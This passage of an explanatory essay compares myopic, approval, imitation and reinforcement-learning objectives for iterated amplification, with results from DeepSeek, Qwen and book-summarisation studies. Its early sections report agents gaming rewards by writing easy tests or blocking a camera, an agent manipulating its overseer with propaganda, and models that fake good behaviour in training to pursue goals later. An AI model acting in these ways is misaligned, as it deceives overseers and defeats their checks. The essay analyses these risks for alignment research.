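Ngo accepts that the equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its training. A long-sighted agent would then seek chances to raise its future rewards, while a myopic one would not do so systematically. But Ngo thinks an agent is very unlikely to stumble on a way to rewrite its training code. If it does tamper, it probably already wanted to, and developers should have prevented that desire from arising.

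This is plausible for rewriting code but less plausible for tampering in general. Writing an easy test or pushing a box in front of a camera needs no special access, and the ordinary agents in MONA found both by trial and error.

Ngo's last and most important argument is that myopic training doesn't prevent manipulation. For example, an agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plan to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is persuaded by it and approves of the first paragraph. With less detailed predictions, the overseer couldn't judge plans that depend on details, such as making a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it.

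This dilemma is a serious but not conclusive objection to the second way of constructing approval. An overseer can predict that a chapter will contain propaganda without reproducing the sentences that make it persuasive. Ngo replies that the overseer can't know whether the propaganda is part of what makes the book sell. That objection holds if the overseer cares only about sales, but H might disapprove of propaganda whether or not it helps sales. In MONA's language model experiments, approval was based on a few simple qualities and involved no detailed predictions, yet the agents still improved. Those tasks were much simpler than building a rocket, so they don't show that this kind of approval would be enough for that.

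Hubinger gave a different answer for imitation, where the overseer never judges the model's actions. The model therefore gains nothing from planning to manipulate the overseer unless the overseer would have produced the same plan. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception but didn't expect imitation to be competitive with other methods.

### A myopic objective can produce a far-sighted model

Ngo, Shah and Hubinger agreed that myopic training need not produce a myopic model. For example, suppose H advises a customer to accept a small price rise now to get a better contract in three years. A model that imitates H perfectly will give the same advice, even though its training never gave it credit for anything that happens in three years. To give such advice in new cases, it must be able to plan that far ahead.

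Several kinds of model could give this answer:

- One works out what H would say and says it.
- Another wants the customer to save money over the long term, and plans for that.
- A third wants low losses in every future round. It gives H's answer as long as that is the best way to get them.

The three models behave alike as long as following H's advice is the best way to achieve each of their aims. Hubinger noted that the third would have a reason to give simpler answers, because they would make its later work easier. This is the incentive across training rounds that fixed targets are supposed to keep hidden, but here it would come from the model's own goal, so holding the targets fixed would not remove it.

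Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* argues that training on short tasks doesn't remove the risk that a model will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. According to the report, a model is more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the task if it is trained on long tasks, or on short tasks that reward long-term planning. Approval that rewards good plans for the distant future seems to be an example of the second kind of training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for MONA, where an agent might think about its own goals and choose a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing them. Training doesn't reward this, but it might still select an agent that would do it.

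Even a model that cares only about its present reward might act for the benefit of its other selves. *Open Problems in Myopia* considers a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' actions may be swapped:

| Payoff to each player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −1 |

A selfish player would always defect without the swap, but the swap makes cooperating better whatever the other player does, because a player who defects may end up as the victim. The post applies this idea to a model that doesn't know whether it is in training or already in use. Such a model might do in one situation what would benefit it in the other, even if it doesn't care about the future.

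Hubinger therefore proposes checking for myopia directly, in addition to using a myopic objective. When the overseer inspects the model's internal workings during training, it would look for signs that the model has goals that extend beyond its current answer. A model that deceives its trainers in order to pursue a goal later must have such a goal, so a model that passed a reliable check could not be deceptive in this way. Under the episode-reward objective, the check could only rule out goals that extend beyond the task, because training deliberately rewards looking ahead within it.

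The check would not cover every danger. Hubinger points out that a fully myopic model could still influence the world through self-fulfilling predictions. If it predicts that the supplier will raise the price, the customer may react by ending the negotiations, which may lead the supplier to raise the price. The model would get credit for being right without having planned beyond its answer.

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2021) built a broader plan around a myopic agent that imitates HCH. In the discussion that followed, critics argued that an agent able to predict far-sighted people must understand long-term consequences and would probably come to care about them. Hubinger agreed that this could happen by default, but not that it has to. Another critic asked whether any objective powerful enough to be useful could be myopic.

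If Hubinger is right, the check has to determine whether the model is using a plan to predict H or to pursue a goal of its own. Detecting long-term planning isn't enough, because a useful imitator has to represent H's plans.

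## Which objective produces the more capable system

A safe training signal is of little use if it is too expensive to train with or if the resulting system can't do the work. Hubinger separates these two concerns. A method is training-competitive if developers with a reasonable lead over their rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if, when it succeeds, the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. A contract adviser that copies a huge team might be excellent but too expensive to train, while one that copies an unaided clerk would be cheap to train but not much use.

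### What each signal costs

Language models already learn by predicting text, so the imitation objective benefits from every general improvement in language modelling. Hubinger thinks the method would probably still be practical if it needed several times the resources of less careful ones, as long as that ratio stayed constant. Hubinger expects imitation to be practical for mainly intellectual work such as general decision-making, but not for skills like fine motor control. Regular inspections could still make the method impractical if training rarely produced a model transparent enough to pass.

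Critics object that imitation wastes effort on unimportant examples because it treats every example alike. Hubinger replies that developers can select the most useful questions or give them more weight, and that a perfect copy would still be the ideal result.

Reinforcement learning needs the model to make many attempts itself, which is especially slow when an attempt involves real-world interaction, such as emailing a supplier and waiting for an answer. Hubinger points out that this inefficiency won't matter if reinforcement learning is the only way to produce capable agents. But a model might also become capable by imitating people, who are already capable agents.

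The two kinds of signal also carry different amounts of information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a single reward provides a roughly fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of length, whereas token-level distillation provides more bits for longer attempts. A pass-or-fail verdict on a 2,000-token answer carries at most one bit, but a teacher model can score all 2,000 tokens.

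In amplification, the choice of objective also affects how much of the team's time training takes. With imitation, developers can reuse a recorded answer many times, as in the 2018 experiments. Approval training needs a rating for every new attempt, unless a reward model predicts the ratings, and its predictions may be wrong.

### Demonstrations against ratings

The case for approval is that people can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced. A music critic who can't play the violin can still tell a good performance from a bad one. If the same is true of the amplified overseer, a model trained on its ratings can learn to do things the overseer couldn't demonstrate.

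*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that training a model on people's preferences between summaries made its summaries much better. They even outperformed the human-written summaries they were compared with, but those came from Reddit posts and were often poor. In a fairer test, the same people would supply both the demonstrations and the ratings.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran that test at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a project close to iterated amplification. The task was to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words in the training set. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model, a version of GPT-3, summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People trained the model on individual steps and judged each summary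 only against the text the model had been given. This spared them from reading the whole book, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

The model first learned to copy summaries that people had written. People then chose the better of two summaries by the model, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to score well with the reward model. The reward for each summary applied only to the step that produced it, so this was effectively the approval objective, though it wasn't called that.

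Wu and colleagues tested the objectives directly against each other with a six-billion-parameter model, using only the first step, summarising passages. Comparing two summaries took people a third as long as writing a demonstration. The table gives human time in units of one such comparison.

| Training data | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 30,000 | About equal to the next row |
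| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 20,000 | About equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 60,000 | Clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 40,000 | Clearly better than the row above |

Extra demonstrations helped less and less, while extra comparisons kept helping. This is good evidence that once a model is competent, people's time is better spent giving ratings than demonstrations, at least for a task that people can also do themselves.

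The results for whole books were more mixed. Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries out of seven. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did significantly better with reinforcement learning than with imitation alone. Over 5% of the summaries from its best version scored six, but that version's summaries were on average much worse than those written by people. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and errors in lower-level summaries accumulated in the higher-level ones. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model reported a proposal of marriage.

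Training on every level of the tree did no better than training on the lowest two levels of one small part of it, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues did not try to distil the whole process into a model that summarises a book in one call. The project therefore compares the two signals only on single steps and does not show which would hold up better over many rounds of amplification.

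### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol is the standard example of a strategy that reinforcement learning can find and people can't foresee. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but experts recognised it as brilliant after the game.

Imitating experts would not have taught AlphaGo to value move 37, and approval from experts would have taught it to avoid the move, because they thought it was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, their version of the approval objective. They still expect that approval can produce superhuman systems and go further than imitation, since an overseer can endorse a good plan it would not have thought of.

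The advantage of the episode-reward objective depends on the quality of the reward. When an agent does something nobody understands, it may have discovered a good strategy, or it may have reached a situation where the reward is wrong. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so high rewards come only from good strategies. A negotiator trained on H's rewards could find both good strategies and errors in the reward, and H might not be able to tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between how well a system can excel in new ways and how strong the evidence is that its actions are beneficial. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes could do only limited harm.

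Go also shows that copying can take a system beyond human ability. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player by copying its own search. But the search could distinguish good positions from bad ones because the program had also learned from the results of the games it played. For amplification, the question is whether a team can improve on the best human ideas without a similar objective measure of success.

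### Insight that nobody can explain

Wei Dai raised this question with Christiano when they discussed where amplification might fail. People sometimes think about a problem for months before a solution suddenly occurs to them. They have presumably been building and testing ways of thinking about it, but they can't observe how their brains do this, so H can't break the process into subquestions for the team. If reinforcement learning eventually produces systems with this kind of insight, a system that copies the team may never match them.

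Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learning agent can learn to be creative, amplification can too, because the team could carry out the same search that the agent does. Wei Dai objected that such a search would be exponentially slow. William_S then described how repeated rounds could speed it up:

1. The team searches all short solutions, which is slow but possible.
2. The next model learns to solve short problems quickly, picking up rules of thumb about where solutions tend to be.
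3. A team of these models searches for longer solutions, using the rules to skip unpromising branches.
4. The next model learns from that search, and the process repeats.

For example, a solution made of 40 yes-or-no choices has over a trillion possible forms. If the models can reliably rule out one option at each of the first 30 choices, only 1,024 forms remain.

In Wei Dai's counterexample, a model has learned a rule for guessing the first choice. When H asks one copy to search the solutions that begin with "yes" and another to search those that begin with "no", the rule is useless because H has already made the first choice. H can't ask the model to use its rule earlier, since neither H nor the model can say what the rule is. William_S suggested also training the model to estimate how likely a partial solution is to lead to a complete one. H could ask for this estimate on each branch before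 searching it, which would make the rule usable without anyone having to state it.

This answers the counterexample but not the general worry. Wei Dai pointed out that a rule might take a different form, such as a procedure that produces a list of complete guesses. William_S thought the team would need only enough rules to keep extending the search, but he wasn't sure this fixed the problem entirely. Within some range of abilities, an ordinary model might be able to solve a problem directly while a team of similar models could not.

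The reply also reintroduces the risks of having a team search. William_S suggested using whatever rules people can describe and limiting the search, which would somewhat lower the quality of the answers. Wei Dai doubted that such a system could compete with one trained without those limits.

Recent results have weakened the claim that systems that start by copying text can't solve problems creatively. A commenter under *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open mathematical problem from the FrontierMath collection, and takes this as a reason to doubt older arguments that amplification must stall. But today's leading models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and a proof is much easier to check than a transit plan, so their success is weak evidence about what imitation can do alone.

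### Learning that continues for years

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a different argument for a ceiling on imitation learning. A person can spend 20 years becoming an expert, with each new idea making further ideas possible. Byrnes calls this "real" continual learning and distinguishes it from keeping track of more information, which a longer memory or a database could help with.

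Byrnes gives the example of a program that starts with random weights and learns to play the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of updates. Developers train a language-model-style network on the whole process to predict the program's moves, then freeze the network's weights. The network may imitate the program as a beginner or as an expert, but Byrnes argues that it can't imitate the program's continued improvement. To do that, its fixed weights would have to reproduce, within its temporary activity, the effect of millions of weight changes that build on one another. An imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but no practical one could.

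Byrnes also imagines a language model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra. He predicts that the model would fail to extend the subject even if given a linear algebra textbook, because every sentence relies on concepts it lacks. A person could extend it after some weeks of study, but only because study changes the person's brain.

Byrnes's readers replied in several ways:

- A model can write notes to itself, and each note can build on the last. Byrnes answers that the model has to read its own notes as freshly as it reads the textbook, with the same frozen weights, so notes about unfamiliar concepts don't help. The commenter thinks that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that it can understand quickly.
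- The limit may come from the network's design. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence each time it runs, whichever objective trained it. A design with a richer memory might avoid the limit.
- Some researchers have trained networks to copy another agent's learning history and report that the copies can learn new tasks. Byrnes replied that a graph offered as evidence didn't show the copy surpassing the best play it had seen. The commenter agreed about the graph, but thought that other results still counted against Byrnes.

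Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement rests on predictions. The second reply seems right about where the limit comes from. If so, the argument doesn't favour reinforcement learning over imitation when developers freeze the finished model in both cases.

Iterated amplification also avoids the narrow version of the argument, because it doesn't freeze the weights permanently. Each round trains a new model on what the team has just worked out. The system learns by repeating these rounds, and imitation only has to transfer the progress made in each one. In the 2018 experiments, X learned to solve larger and larger problems in this way.

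In the comments, Byrnes makes a broader claim that does apply to amplification. He thinks a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. A reader pointed to a recent system that seemed to do something similar in mathematics. Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. He left the disagreement for future evidence to resolve.

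The humans in HCH may face the textbook problem too. If each works only briefly, like Yudkowsky's one-day helpers, nobody in the tree spends a month learning a new field. Developers could let H study between rounds, but the tree would then contain only what H had learned, and H would become the bottleneck that amplification is supposed to remove.

### Direct comparisons on language models

Developers have compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same starting models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition.

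| Comparison | Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| | MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| | AIME 2025 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| *Distillation Defenses*, 32 billion parameters | Average of three mathematics tests | 93.6 | 91.4 |

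The first comparison comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained one copy of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It trained another copy to imitate R1, using 800,000 examples. The copy trained by imitation did better on every test.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also compares computing time. Qwen's developers took a student model that had already learned from a teacher model's text and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours (hours on one AI chip), while on-policy distillation took 1,800 and gave better results.

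The Qwen developers also gave each model 64 attempts at every AIME 2024 problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The starting model solved 90%. Reinforcement learning left this figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in models with seven billion parameters. It concluded that the starting model's abilities limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, and that distillation from a stronger teacher can exceed this limit.

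These results don't establish a permanent limit. DeepSeek at first got no meaningful gains from reinforcement learning on two smaller models, but got substantial gains on larger ones. R1, the teacher behind the strong distillation results, had itself been trained with extensive reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

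*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with reinforcement learning beating distillation on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and by 2.2 points at 32 billion. The larger model's result depended on the training problems. Another model of that size, trained by reinforcement learning on questions that were probably too easy, averaged only 85.1%. All three tests were also fairly easy for these models, leaving little room for a difference. The reversal is a good reason not to treat the 2025 results as a general law, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better on harder problems.

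The comparisons apply only partly to amplification. In most of them, distillation was inexpensive partly because the teacher was a single stronger model that someone had already paid to train. Amplification has to create its teacher in each round, from a person and copies of a model no stronger than the previous round's. The rewards were also mostly checkable, as with a mathematical answer or a program that passes its tests, whereas a transit plan has no answer key. DeepSeek stresses that its reinforcement learning depended on reliable checks, and says that using a language model to compare answers with a known solution works less well for long or open-ended writing.

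### When the teacher is the student with help

Self-distillation is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student given extra help, such as a correct solution or error messages. This makes it more like amplification than the comparisons above.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested whether this works. An earlier study reported that one version, SDPO, beat reinforcement learning at programming, but that study trained and tested the models on the same problems, changing only some of the checks. Adhinarta and colleagues held out half the problems for testing and ran each method four times on three models. The table gives the change in the percentage of new problems solved.

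| Model | Reinforcement learning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

Self-distillation improved performance on the training problems faster at first, which explains the earlier result. The two Qwen models eventually did better on those problems too with reinforcement learning.

Self-distillation also caused more forgetting. When Qwen3-8B was trained on one of four sciences, self-distillation lowered its average score on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about one point. After training on tool use, however, self-distillation did slightly better on the other subjects. Forgetting would be a serious problem for amplification because each new model has to answer every kind of subquestion the next team might ask.

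Adhinarta and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training on reasoning tasks, plausibly because it moves the model less far from its starting point. They also prove that copying and reinforcement learning need not differ. Suppose an answer earns R = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the teacher π\* is the best possible model under a KL penalty of strength β:

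π\*(y) = π(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the student is right 20% of the time and β is 1, this teacher is right 40% of the time, and otherwise answers just as the student does. Because R is only ever 0 or 1, exp(R/β) equals 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1)R. The direction that makes the teacher's answers more likely is therefore

Σ π\*(y) ∇log π(y) = [(exp(1/β) − 1) / Z] × ∇E[R]

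The 1 drops out, as a baseline does in REINFORCE. The remaining term is the reinforcement learning update multiplied by a positive number, so for a single question, copying this teacher moves the student in the direction that raises its reward.

The real teachers fell well short of this ideal. Adhinarta and colleagues measured how closely each method's update matched the direction that would raise rewards on new programming problems, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning scored 0.12 and self-distillation −0.17.

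A second method was tested on mathematics. The copy saw a worked solution, and the student answered without first reasoning at length. Qwen3-8B went from 19% to 33% when the copy saw the right solution, but it also reached 33% when the copy saw the solution to a different problem, and 45% when the copy saw no solution. The student had mostly learned the copy's habit of reasoning at length, and the worked solution contributed nothing.

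These are warning signs for imitating an amplified team, though they cover only two methods and two families of models. The help also differed from an amplified team's. A copy that has seen the solution knows the answer but may not know how to reach it, whereas an amplified team reaches its answer through subquestions, which the next model can also learn. Adhinarta and colleagues leave out newer versions of self-distillation and tasks whose answers nobody can check.

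### Imitation first, reinforcement learning afterwards

Developers rarely use only one signal. DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, some supervised and some with reinforcement learning, and calls both indispensable. It also trained R1-Zero from the same base model using only reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
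| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero did about as well as R1 on the mathematics and science tests, but was far worse at following instructions and answering open-ended requests. R1 also had further reinforcement learning, so the gap is not all due to imitation. The results still fit DeepSeek's explanation that supervised training matters most where a reliable reward is hard to define, and reinforcement learning matters most where people haven't written down the best way of reasoning.

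Starting with imitation also avoids the slow start that William_S expected of reinforcement learning when good answers are rare. Many reinforcement learning methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and learn nothing if all of them fail. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing eight in a row. William_S cited AlphaGo as a precedent because it began by learning to predict experts' moves. This taught it only some of what the experts knew, but enough to guide a search to better moves.

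In 2018, Christiano and colleagues expected that many important uses of amplification would need a learned reward. The book-summarising project, on which Christiano worked, trained its models first on demonstrations and then with a learned reward. The demonstrations gave diminishing returns, which supports the move to a learned reward.

Researchers now also combine these training signals within a single stage. *H²SD* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on a model's successful attempts and self-distillation on its failures, where marking an attempt wrong gives little information about how to improve. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps a right-or-wrong check alongside self-distillation, because a model trained by self-distillation alone explores too little and tends to settle on a narrow set of answers.

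For amplification, a mixed scheme would first train a model to copy the team, then add the team's ratings once more demonstrations stop helping. The ratings would matter most on tasks where the team can no longer demonstrate a better answer, which are also the tasks where its mistakes are hardest to notice.
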